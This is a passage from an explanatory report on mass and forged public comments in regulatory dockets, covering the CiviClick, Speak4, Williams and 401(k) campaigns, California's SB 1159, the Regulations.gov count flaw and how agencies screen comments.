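CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from what Clevinger called its "database of advocates". It turned the technical language of the rules into a message about household budgets and guaranteed Klink certain results. When staff amended the proposal, they told the campaign that its emails addressed the old version. CiviClick then ran a second round that produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total was about 20,000, the first round produced roughly 5,000 and the second 15,000.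 The district normally receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

If each email came from a different person, about 4 percent of the people contacted responded. That rate seems plausible for a form that takes little effort to send, so the volume alone is not a sign of fabrication.

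Even willing senders may have misunderstood the rules. In the interview, Klink said that people replacing an appliance "wouldn't have been able to buy a natural gas replacement", or would have had to pay taxes to do so, and that one of the two rules covered air conditioners. SoCalGas (the region's gas utility) and other opponents wrongly called the rules a "ban", according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). If CiviClick's messages also called the rules a ban, some residents objected to a measure the board was not voting on.

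Nobody has publicly identified who paid for the campaign. Sempra, which owns SoCalGas, is an obvious suspect because it is a client of Klink's lobbying firm, California Strategies. But the firm has more than 100 clients, including landlords and other energy groups, and Klink also runs a separate firm of his own. Clevinger said that Klink had "raised the money", which could mean there were several donors. Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid and how much.

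### Who wrote the emails and who agreed to send them

Accounts of the campaign often fail to distinguish between text written by a language model, text that software varied for willing senders, and emails sent without the named person's consent. Forging consent doesn't require AI, as the lead generators showed in the net neutrality case.

There is some evidence that emails were sent without people's consent, but it is slight. The district's cybersecurity team wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorized them. Of the five who answered, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails. Even if the five had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being unauthorized. But they were self-selected, and people startled to learn of an email in their name may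 be more likely to answer. The district said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

Later accounts made this result sound larger. Associations of California cities and counties wrote to the legislature that "many" people had denied knowing about the messages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Nichols correctly wrote that a majority of those who replied had denied it, but she did not mention that this majority was three people.

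Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that the three might have forgotten, which is possible because filling in a web form is not very memorable. He also said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from revealing how CiviClick had found the senders or produced the emails, so nobody outside the campaign can check his explanation.

Takemura describes other oddities that staff found. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for his "opposition" to a rule that his agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, because a platform can send mail from its own address for people who have agreed. The email to Nastri suggests that nobody read it carefully before it went out, which could happen whether it was forged or sent by a real resident who clicked without reading.

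There is no public evidence that a language model wrote the emails. The Los Angeles Times first published its investigation without a response from CiviClick, and GovTech reprinted that version as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a headline that treated AI authorship as fact. Clevinger then told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though CiviClick was using the tool in others. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect but did not conclude that AI had generated them.

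Dylan Plummer, who campaigns for electric heating at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. CiviClick's marketing offers some support for his doubt. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the company advertises an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines. Clevinger had boasted in the sponsored interview that the campaign sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" rather than the form letters that other platforms send.

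A program could also personalize emails without a language model by picking from a list of prepared sentences, much like the one that swapped synonyms in 2017. Based on Clevinger's account, software probably varied the emails to some extent, but AI authorship remains a guess. The emails are public records, so a researcher could look for a shared template, as Kao did with the net neutrality comments, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

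### What influenced the board

Klink and Clevinger both claimed credit for the result. Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won "by one vote". The margin was two votes, though one member changing sides would have made it a tie. Both men were advertising their services, so their claims are poor evidence of the campaign's effect.

According to the Los Angeles Times, unnamed agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. This is better evidence, since they worked with the board and knew how unusual the volume was. But they did not vote, and staff who had spent two years on the rules might prefer to blame a suspicious email campaign for the defeat. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

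A coalition that included SoCalGas also persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Takemura reports that the utility and its allies encouraged mayors to write letters, testify and pass resolutions. Klink described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. Board members included county supervisors, a mayor and a city councilwoman, who probably give more weight to a resolution from a neighboring city than to an email from a stranger.

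The federal government opposed the rules too. Bill Essayli, the U.S. Attorney in Los Angeles, warned that his office would sue if the board passed "illegal bans or penalties on gas appliances". The threat was credible because a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.

More than 200 people spoke for and against the rules at the meeting on June 6. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, voted no and said the rules would penalize people by making household appliances more expensive. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that she wished the proposal were "more carrot than stick". Neither mentioned the emails in the remarks that Floodlight quotes. Cost was the campaign's main message, but they could also have heard that concern from the cities, the speakers or the utility, or already held it themselves.

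After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7–4 to consider less stringent options. This suggests that some members wanted a milder rule rather than none, which is consistent with genuine doubts about cost. As of March 2026, the district had not announced when it would return to the proposal.

The emails probably added to the pressure, and the vote was so close that even a small effect could have mattered. But there is no good evidence that the rules would have passed without them, and the cities' opposition looks at least as important. Interviews with the seven members who voted no, or their correspondence from those months, would be more informative than anything Klink or the district has said.

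The rules' defeat benefited SoCalGas, because customers who switch to electric heating buy less gas. But the company's survival hardly depended on the vote, since the targets would have tightened over nine years and applied only to new appliances.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area left stronger evidence of false names. The Bay Area Air District was planning to phase out gas water heaters, eventually in 2.8 million households. Opponents emailed its board to warn about the cost to homeowners and ask for more economic studies first. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of the emails came from Speak4, a software company paid by a business group called the Bay Area Council. The Council's Common Sense Coalition ran the campaign. Speak4 also advertises AI.

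The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reports that residents denied sending the emails. Takemura puts their number at ten. If there were about 85 emails, more than one in ten was sent in the name of someone who denied sending it, and the newspaper may not have reached everyone on the list. As in Southern California, the denials are evidence that names were used without consent, but they do not show whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

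In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. Green also found that Chevron, a Council member, gave the group about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron owns a refinery that the district regulates, and environmental advocates told Green that the extra economic studies the Council wanted for all future rules could also benefit refineries. But Takemura reports that the district received the Speak4 emails in 2025, before this payment, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them. The Council did not answer Green's questions about how it used the money.

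In North Carolina, mass emails failed to win the local support that Williams, a pipeline company based in Oklahoma, wanted for an expansion of its Transco gas pipeline. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that, from early July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County received between 1,000 and 1,500 emails in favor of the expansion, by one commissioner's count. The messages were nearly identical. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from an address that began with "sexdemon".

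When two commissioners wrote back to constituents, the constituents said they had not sent the emails. Don Martin, the board's Republican chair, told a Williams employee at a public meeting in August, "They didn't know who Transco was." Forgetting is a less convincing explanation here because only weeks had passed.

Williams, its employee and CiviClick gave different accounts of how the emails came about:

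- A corporate representative of Williams said that residents had sent each message themselves from a web page and could check the draft first.
- The employee, Mike Atchie, told commissioners that Williams had asked outside "groups" to communicate with them. He said that senders had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", and he would not confirm that they had agreed to the specific message.
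- Clevinger said that CiviClick was only "a conduit" and that another company, which he would not name, had used its platform on Williams's behalf.

Atchie's account may explain how an advocacy company could believe it had consent while the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. Someone who once agreed to support reliable energy might later find their name on an email about a pipeline they had never heard of. CiviClick also drew its Southern California senders from a database of advocates, and the public does not know what those people agreed to when they joined it.

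Atchie apologized. Later that month the commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny the permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Dan Besse, the commissioner who had counted the emails, said their sloppiness had not caused the vote but had not helped. The sloppiness made him wonder how carefully the company maintained its pipelines. The resolution was not binding, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides on the permit, and Soraghan thought approval was still likely.

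The commissioners knew before they voted that something was wrong because they had answered a few emails. The South Coast board had 20,000 emails from four counties, and the public learned about the denials only months after the board's decision.

Officials in several other places have also received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

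### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles District Attorney to investigate the South Coast emails, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). In March, 22 state and local elected officials asked Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate both California campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Nichols suggested fraud and identity theft as possible crimes.

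No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote that month, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. An investigation could settle much of what remains uncertain, because a prosecutor could demand the records CiviClick presumably has of whom it contacted, who responded and who paid. New York's Attorney General needed that kind of access, and more than three years, to establish what the lead generators had done in 2017.

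Nastri told the board in March that district staff were considering a "more aggressive" check of the emails and a secure portal for comments. By June, the district was also considering whether to require human verification for every submission.

### California's new law on AI and public comment

The legislature acted faster than the prosecutors. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on February 18, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The bill passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

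The text of *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) excludes AI systems from the "persons" and "members of the public" who may take part in proceedings under seven state laws, including those on rulemaking and open meetings. People may still use AI for their own comments if they submit no more than a person ordinarily would. The act also forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person submitted something to an agency.

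Cabaldon justified the bill with the South Coast case, which he said involved at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to that campaign even if every email had been forged. The act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an ordinary program that copies names into prepared text probably does not qualify. The word "knowingly" might also protect a client that relied on a contractor's promises. The section containing the ban specifies no penalty.

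Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials would have no clear way to tell which comments came from AI. They argued that officials would have to question commenters to find out, although California's open meetings law for local bodies lets people comment without giving a name. A late amendment protected people who use AI to write their own comments but did not solve this problem. The act lets agencies use the detection tools that state law requires large AI companies to provide. According to the Assembly committee, those tools cover audio, images and video, so they would be little help with emailed comments.

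The committee's analysis noted that no agency treated AI systems as people and that the bill's effect was therefore "not entirely clear". The effect is especially unclear for a company run by AI. According to the act's findings, "person" still includes legally recognized entities "capable of genuine participation in democratic governance". An AI-run corporation could claim to be such an entity, and an agency that did not want its comments could argue that the corporation was only an AI system with a corporate name.

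## Template comments and inflated counts in federal dockets, 2026

In spring 2026, someone filed nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Labor Department proposal on retirement savings by putting different names on five prepared texts. That summer, two researchers added about a million to the comment count on another federal docket by typing a number into a form. Neither method requires a language model, and California's new ban on using AI to pose as a person would not cover either.

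### The 401(k) proposal and who would gain

A 401(k) plan is a retirement account that workers pay into through their employer, who selects the investments they can choose from. Employers are already allowed to include many alternative assets, such as private equity (mostly stakes in companies not traded on a stock exchange). Few do, because workers can sue an employer who selects investments carelessly. The department's proposal of March 30, 2026, would give employers a safe harbor. Courts would presume that an employer acted prudently if it properly considered six factors: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The rule would carry out an executive order that Donald Trump signed in August 2025.

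Private equity firms pushed hard for the rule because it could let them manage more of the roughly $10 trillion in 401(k) accounts, according to The Daily Beast. Some of them need new money. Private equity firms held 33,575 unsold companies at the end of June, according to PitchBook data cited in The Daily Upside's *Do Employees Even Want Alts in 401(k)s?*. Funds that lend to companies are also under strain. Early in 2026, investors in one Blue Owl fund asked to withdraw 41 percent of its value, about eight times the fund's limit, according to Money Talks News' *Trump’s Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity*. The rule could therefore matter more to some of these firms than the repeal of net neutrality did to broadband companies, although nobody has shown that any firm's survival depends on it.

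Employers would gain too, since they would face fewer lawsuits. *Wall Street Wants to Change the Rules for Your 401(k)* (Kiel, 2026) describes the same change as a loss for workers, who would find it harder to hold an employer accountable for expensive or unproven investments.

### Five texts in seven days

The docket had received more than 47,000 comments when the comment period closed on June 1. About 43,000 were form letters, roughly 31,000 against the proposal and 12,000 in favor, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. DOL’s 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026), a law firm's paper that supports the rule. The firm assumed that organizations on both sides had provided the templates, which was reasonable in June.

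Bloomberg published a closer examination of the supportive letters on August 13. They arrived between April 29 and May 5 in nearly equal daily numbers, about 1,700 a day, and then stopped. One template always began by thanking Trump, another was written as if by a retiree, and a third praised "democratizing" access to private markets. Comments based on the same template had the same punctuation and line breaks, and the only obvious difference was the name.

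Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of the people named in the comments. In five cases, the person named or a relative said that person had not submitted the comment, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). One comment from May carried the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Bloomberg searched public records nationwide and found no one else with that name. Another carried the name of Lyngrid Rawlings, a former Foreign Service officer who died in 2024. Karl Giberson, a retired professor in Massachusetts, said the comment under his name did not reflect his views at all.

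Five cases cannot show how many of the 12,000 comments were forged. But the comments' shared format and timing suggest that one operation filed them all, and at least some of the people it named had not recently agreed to sign. Some of the others may have consented, as a few people probably did in the broadband industry's 2017 campaign.

Nobody has publicly identified a sponsor. Bloomberg asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organizations that had backed the rule, and none said they knew who was responsible. Motive doesn't narrow the search much, because the organizations that openly filed supportive comments include investment managers with over $13 trillion between them, the main employer groups, and the trade associations for private equity and private credit. The comments could also have come from a contractor, as in the net neutrality case.

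No published account offers evidence that a language model wrote the comments. Mail merge, a decades-old office tool that inserts names from a list into a fixed letter, would have been enough to produce them. The program that swapped synonyms in the 2017 net neutrality comments was more sophisticated than mail merge.

### Which traces varied text would remove

A language model could have removed the most obvious trace by writing 12,000 different comments. The other traces had nothing to do with wording:

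- The daily totals were nearly equal because of how the sender scheduled the filing. A simple program could have spread the comments unevenly over the nine-week comment period.
- The comments had no email addresses, towns or signatures, which nearly all the opponents provided. A sender could buy these details or make them up.
- The dead signers and the denials came from the list of names. A sender could remove dead people by checking the list against death records, but living people can still say that they never signed.

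If the names were invented, there would be no real people to deny having sent the comments. The college student who flooded the net neutrality docket avoided denials this way. But a reporter who searches public records for several rare names and finds none of them has good reason to suspect that the names are fake.

Varied text would also have helped the sender by making the even daily totals harder to notice, since they are easy to see only after someone has separated the batch from the other comments. Reporters used the templates to do that, though in this docket they could probably have found the batch without them. It contained the vast majority of the supportive comments, according to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*, so sorting by position and date would have shown a week of sudden support from people who left no contact details. The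 same batch would be much harder to isolate in a docket with many genuine supporters.

The New Republic also contrasts the templates with the "differing language" of the opposing comments. It probably overstates the contrast, since Gibson Dunn classified about 31,000 of the opposing comments as form letters, though some opponents may have edited theirs before sending them. The timing of the supportive batch, its missing details and the denials are together stronger evidence against it.

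### What the 12,000 comments could have changed

The Labor Department told Bloomberg that it focuses on the substance of a comment, not on who sent it or how many people made the same point. That is roughly what the law requires, and the industry was already well represented in substantive comments. Gibson Dunn counted 121 comments of at least 500 words in favor of the rule and 101 against. It called this a "pronounced majority", though only about 55 percent were in favor.

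These longer comments asked for specific changes. SIFMA, a trade group for the securities industry, wanted the rule to say that employers may decide whether a factor is relevant. CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, wanted all six factors to be mandatory. In June, Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* predicted that comments would affect details like these but not whether the rule was adopted, because Trump had made clear what he wanted. The template comments that news reports describe contain only general praise, so an agency could adopt little from them.

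The 12,000 comments made the docket look more balanced. They accounted for more than a quarter of the form letters, and without them nearly all the form letters would have opposed the rule. Two months before Bloomberg questioned the batch, Axios noted that thousands of supportive comments mentioned "democratization". Many of these were probably copies of the third template, although genuine supporters also had reason to use the word, which comes from the title of Trump's order.

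After Bloomberg's report, the comments brought the rule bad publicity. In September, Representatives Bobby Scott and Jamie Raskin and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the Attorney General and the FBI to investigate, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*. Scott and Sanders also asked the Labor Department's inspector general to audit the comment process. Nobody has confirmed that an investigation is under way. Scott had signed a similar request in January 2018, after false comments appeared in the dockets of at least five agencies, including the Labor Department (Hanna, 2018, *House Democrats Want Investigation Into Fake Public Comments on Rules*).

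Investigators might find the sender fairly quickly if the comments came through the bulk-filing system on Regulations.gov, because the General Services Administration, which runs the site, registers users of that system. The search would be harder if the sender used the ordinary web form.

The department sent the final rule to the White House for review on November 5, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026). It was still under review in the latest reports, from November, and the text is not public. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and take control in January. They could try to void the rule, but Trump could veto the attempt. When the text appears, comparing it with the proposal will show whether SIFMA or CFP Board got what it asked for, but not whether the template comments had any effect.

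### A count that anyone could raise

Until September 2026, there was an easier way to make a docket appear to have many comments than the 401(k) campaign's method, which needed a name for each one. The Regulations.gov page for the White House budget office's proposal on federal grants showed 496,606 comments, and reporters wrote that the proposal had drawn 500,000. But the site had published only 164,654. Marcum and Haddad showed in July how such a large gap could arise.

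When a commenter attached a file, the form asked whether the file contained comments from more than one person or entity. Anyone who answered yes could enter a number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public count. The question was presumably meant for organizations that submit thousands of letters or signatures in one file, but the site accepted whatever number the commenter entered.

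Marcum and Haddad tested this on a docket of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. By the next day, the count had risen from 310 to more than a million, an increase that a single entry of 999,999 could have produced. They published what they had done. Weiss had withdrawn his comments on Idaho's waiver, but the false total from their test was displayed while the public could still comment on the proposal, and it was still there in October.

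The grants figure therefore overstated the number of comments, though it may have been a more accurate count of people. An organization that uploaded a petition with 50,000 signatures and entered 50,000 would have used the form as intended, but readers of the total could not tell such an entry from an invented number. Even 164,654 comments is a very large response, so the reporters were right that the proposal had attracted unusual interest.

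### Why the count matters outside the agency

Officials working on the grants proposal could read the comments, and a higher total gave them no new arguments to answer. Reporters and politicians are more likely to rely on the total because it is easy to find and reading the comments takes weeks. In June, Axios put the number of 401(k) comments in its headline and told readers, "Yes, that is a lot." The Daily Upside's *DOL’s Private Assets in 401(k)s Proposal Draws 40,000 Comment Letters* also led with the number. Both articles then described the arguments on each side, so a large count can at least help get a dispute into the news.

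A legislator who sees such a headline may pressure the agency in the belief that voters care about the rule, so an inflated count could influence a decision even if the agency ignored it. However, no published evidence shows that the grants figure changed a legislator's position.

The count is also poorly suited to a company that wants a rule adopted, because it does not show which side the commenters took. Readers may well assume that a huge response to a controversial proposal means opposition. To show support, a company needs actual comments with names on them, and those names can expose the campaign, as they did in the 401(k) docket.

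### The correction in September

GSA removed the question from the form on September 4. Marcum and Haddad found the date by comparing copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive. A copy saved at 12:15 that afternoon still contained the question, and one saved at 3:14 did not. By September 10, the agency had also relabeled the count to show that it includes unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad do not know whether their post or the press coverage of it prompted the correction.

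GSA did not correct the old totals. To see whether other people had inflated counts, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most, the number of comments received was close to the number posted, but a few had gaps that were hard to explain.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
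|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants proposal | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers entered on the form |
| Bureau of Land Management docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, probably a number entered on the form |
| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Unproven, probably a number entered on the form |
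| EPA proposal on federally protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | One posted letter can stand for thousands |

The EPA's docket shows that a large gap can have an innocent explanation. The aircraft order is much stranger, because such orders usually draw only a handful of comments. Lobbyists have no obvious reason to make one look popular, so a typing mistake or a prank seems at least as likely as an attempt at influence.

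The 401(k) total does not appear to have the same problem, even though its comment period fell before the correction, because Gibson Dunn's categories add up to roughly the 47,000 comments reported. The problem also does not affect Marcum and Paine's figures on how many comments dockets usually receive, because they counted only published comments.

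## How agencies screen, sort and answer mass comments

A federal agency may not decide a rule by counting comments, but it still has to find out what they contain. Varied, plausible text from language models makes some steps of this work much more laborious but barely affects others.

### From intake to reply

Comments reach an agency through Regulations.gov, its own website, bulk uploads and the mail. Staff or contractors log them and post them online, withholding material that should not be public, such as someone else's medical records. Nobody judges the arguments at this stage, so plausible prose makes little difference.

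Agencies next remove duplicates. Richard Revesz, who headed the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) under President Biden, reported that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments on a proposal to 30,000 distinct ones.

One way to find near-copies is MinHash, which Spangher and colleagues used to group comments for their DOCKET study. It treats each comment as a set of short, overlapping runs of words, for example every run of five. The similarity of comments A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

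J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing 300,000 comments directly would mean checking about 45 billion pairs. MinHash instead gives each run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each comment. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals J. Repeating this with perhaps a hundred different numberings gives each comment a short list of numbers, and the share that match between two comments is a good estimate of J.

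The software groups two copies of a long form letter that differ by one added sentence, because they share most of their five-word runs. Changing every fifth word leaves none of those runs intact, and the similarity score J falls to about zero. A language model asked to rewrite the letter usually changes more than that.

Losing this step could add years of staff work. If staff spent five minutes on each distinct comment, 30,000 comments would take 2,500 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. All 300,000 would take that person about twelve years.

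Staff then sort the remaining comments by argument and by the provision they concern. If a thousand comments reword the same objection, someone has to read each one to group them, unless software can compare their meaning.

Comments that make different points take even more work to process. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models how 558 proposed rules should change, the models commented on 78 to 99 percent of the provisions in a proposal, while human commenters together had addressed 46 percent. More than half of the models' claims made new points about topics that people had raised. A campaign using such models could therefore give staff many new points to consider, including some on provisions that no one else had addressed.

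Finally, the agency answers the significant issues in the preamble to the final rule. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the federal limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change.

This last step takes more work when comments raise new points, but reworded letters add little to it. A court may later disagree with the agency about which points were significant, so the agency's lawyers have reason to answer any that look plausible. Answering them takes time, and the delay would suit an organization that prefers the existing rule, even if the agency rejected every point.

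### Recommendations and tools since 2021

ACUS (2021) responded to people commenting in new ways and at scales that could strain agencies' methods. In a nonbinding recommendation, it asked the General Services Administration (GSA) to provide a common tool for removing duplicates. It said agencies could post one example from a set of identical comments if they explained this and counted the rest in the reported total. It also said they should, where feasible, flag comments they had identified as computer-generated. ACUS favored checks that a human is submitting the comment, and a way for people to have comments falsely filed in their names removed or made anonymous.

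Biden told OIRA to consider guidance or tools for all three kinds of troublesome comment. Revesz's account of the work that followed describes tools and meetings but no formal guidance. OIRA worked with GSA on removing duplicates and on adding checks when comments enter the system. It also set up an informal group in which dozens of officials share advice on problems such as false names. The most concrete result Revesz reported was the tool for removing duplicates, but varied text undermines that tool the most.

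ACUS returned to the subject in 2026, advertising in April for consultants to study how agencies process public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* also lists a request from ACUS for public comments on the question. ACUS does not appear to have issued new recommendations yet.

### What each defense would cost

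The CAPTCHA on Regulations.gov slows automated filing, but it does not verify that commenters use their own names, and a person can solve the puzzles for a program. Spangher and colleagues had a person solve the CAPTCHAs while their software downloaded comments from the site. Harder puzzles would also keep out some people with poor eyesight or little computer experience.

Email confirmation would do more against false names. The agency would send a link to the address on the comment and post the comment only after someone clicked it. In 2017, many of the people whose names the lead generators used would have received the message. It would have been less effective against the college student, because software can open a disposable mailbox and click a link. Genuine commenters who overlook the message or have no email would not have their comments posted. The South Coast district got only five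 answers to its 172 messages, although answering questions takes more effort than clicking a link.

Requiring proof of identity, such as a government login, would stop most false names. It would also end anonymous comments, which protect people such as an employee who describes what a regulated company does, or an immigrant who criticizes the agency deciding their case. Even if the agency kept names private, these people would have to trust it with theirs. ACUS's *Rulemaking Comments*, an earlier recommendation, asked agencies to publish policies on anonymous comments, which lets each agency decide whether to accept them.

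The merit of a legal objection doesn't depend on who makes it, so agencies have little reason to require every commenter's name. Identity matters more when a comment's value depends on its author's experience, as with the fictional social worker generated by Weiss's model. An agency could ask for proof only before relying on such testimony, so most commenters would not have to provide any.

Labeling mass comments would show readers which letters came from a campaign, but software finds campaigns mostly by their repeated wording. A union whose members all sent the same letter would get the label, while a company that had a model rewrite its letter 10,000 times might not. The label could then make the union's open campaign look less genuine than the company's disguised one.

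AI-text detectors make too many mistakes for agencies to use them to decide which comments count. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of human text and 90 percent of machine text, and that models wrote 50 of the 1,000 comments in a docket. It would flag 45 of those 50, along with 95 comments that people wrote, so about two-thirds of the flagged comments would be human-written.

Even correctly identifying a comment as AI-written would not help an agency much in deciding how to treat it. Revesz notes that AI tools might help someone new to rulemaking draft a comment, and the agency has to answer a serious objection however its author drafted it.

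Penalties for false attribution put almost no burden on ordinary commenters. But someone has to find the culprit and show what the sponsor knew, which New York could not do with the broadband companies. The law would deter sponsors more if it required any organization that pays for comments to keep proof that each signer had agreed, and fined those without it.

Agencies can also ignore the number of comments, as federal law already largely requires, though elected local boards can hardly do so. This removes much of the reward for filing a million copies, but it saves little work, because staff have to read a comment before they know that it adds nothing. It also disappoints commenters, who tend to see commenting as a vote, according to the description of the Federalist Society panel discussion *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*. An essay in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Conference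 of the United States* collection suggests that agencies could relieve the pressure by seeking the public's views in other ways.

Email confirmation and penalties on sponsors look like the best remedies for false names because they still allow anonymous comments and place little burden on genuine commenters.

### H.R. 9643

A bill in Congress, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643), combines several of these defenses. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would require agencies to label mass comments and verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments. Within two years, GAO would report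 on how common computer-generated comments are, how to identify them and how they affect rulemaking.

A person who pasted in a chatbot's letter would pass the human check. So would a person who signed a neighbor's name, because the bill does not require agencies to verify names. It is less clear how an agency would apply the check to a union that uploads 50,000 members' letters in one file.

The original text of H.R. 9643 also let an agency post a single example of a mass comment with the number of copies. This would make dockets easier to read but harder to audit. Reporters found dead signers in the 401(k) docket because they could see the name on each comment, and posting five sample letters with totals would have hidden those names. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), offered by House Oversight Committee chair James Comer, drops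 the option.

The House passed an earlier version by voice vote in May 2024. Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* quotes a supporter who said it would "simply allow agencies to post a representative sample" of mass comments. The committee approved the 2026 bill with amendments on July 22 by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and Legis1 lists only Republicans in favor and only Democrats against. It is unclear why Democrats turned against the bill. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that he had changed it to meet their concerns and that "no one should oppose" it.

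The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. The bill will lapse when the new Congress takes office in January, and a new version would need support from Democrats, who will then control the House.

### Agencies that read comments with language models

Even if H.R. 9643 became law, staff would still have to read thousands of differently worded comments that real people had knowingly submitted. Software that sorts text by meaning could shorten this work. Spangher and colleagues found that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments.

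According to a Bloomberg report quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The same report describes the Department of Transportation's use of AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

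Sorting comments into support and opposition has limited legal use. It could do harm if staff used the labels to choose what to read, because a trade group that supports a rule may still have found a serious flaw in one of its definitions. Sorting by issue and provision is more useful because agencies organize their replies that way.

The Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decisions, and former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, said it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to sorting comments, because courts mainly review the reasons an agency gives and the record behind them, and judges cannot see how a human employee sorted comments either.

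How officials use the output matters more. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency may fail in its duty to consider and answer comments if it merely approves what a model produces. He concedes that courts have not tested this argument. A commenter would have a simpler case if the software missed their serious objection, because the objection would be in the docket and the final rule would not answer it.

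Caputo is more hopeful about machine reading. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system in the rulemaking record, covering its purpose, testing and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. For comments, an audit could be fairly simple. Staff could read 300 randomly chosen comments in full and check whether the software had missed a significant point in any of them. If it had missed none, the share of all comments with a missed point would probably be below 1 percent, but in a docket of 100,000 comments that could still mean hundreds of missed points.

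### DOCKET and the question of fair summaries

A system can be accurate on average and still serve some groups of commenters badly. The DOCKET study, published in November 2026, offers indirect evidence about this. Spangher and colleagues used 16 filing systems to collect 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. They then used language models to split proposals into individual requirements and comments into individual claims.

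The benchmark uses 558 proposals and 43,371 distinct claims from real comments on them. Three OpenAI models and two from Meta read each proposal and suggested changes. Another model classified each suggestion as making the same point as a real comment, the opposite point or neither. The researchers measured each model's agreement with each group of commenters as the share of "same" results among all "same" and "opposite" results.

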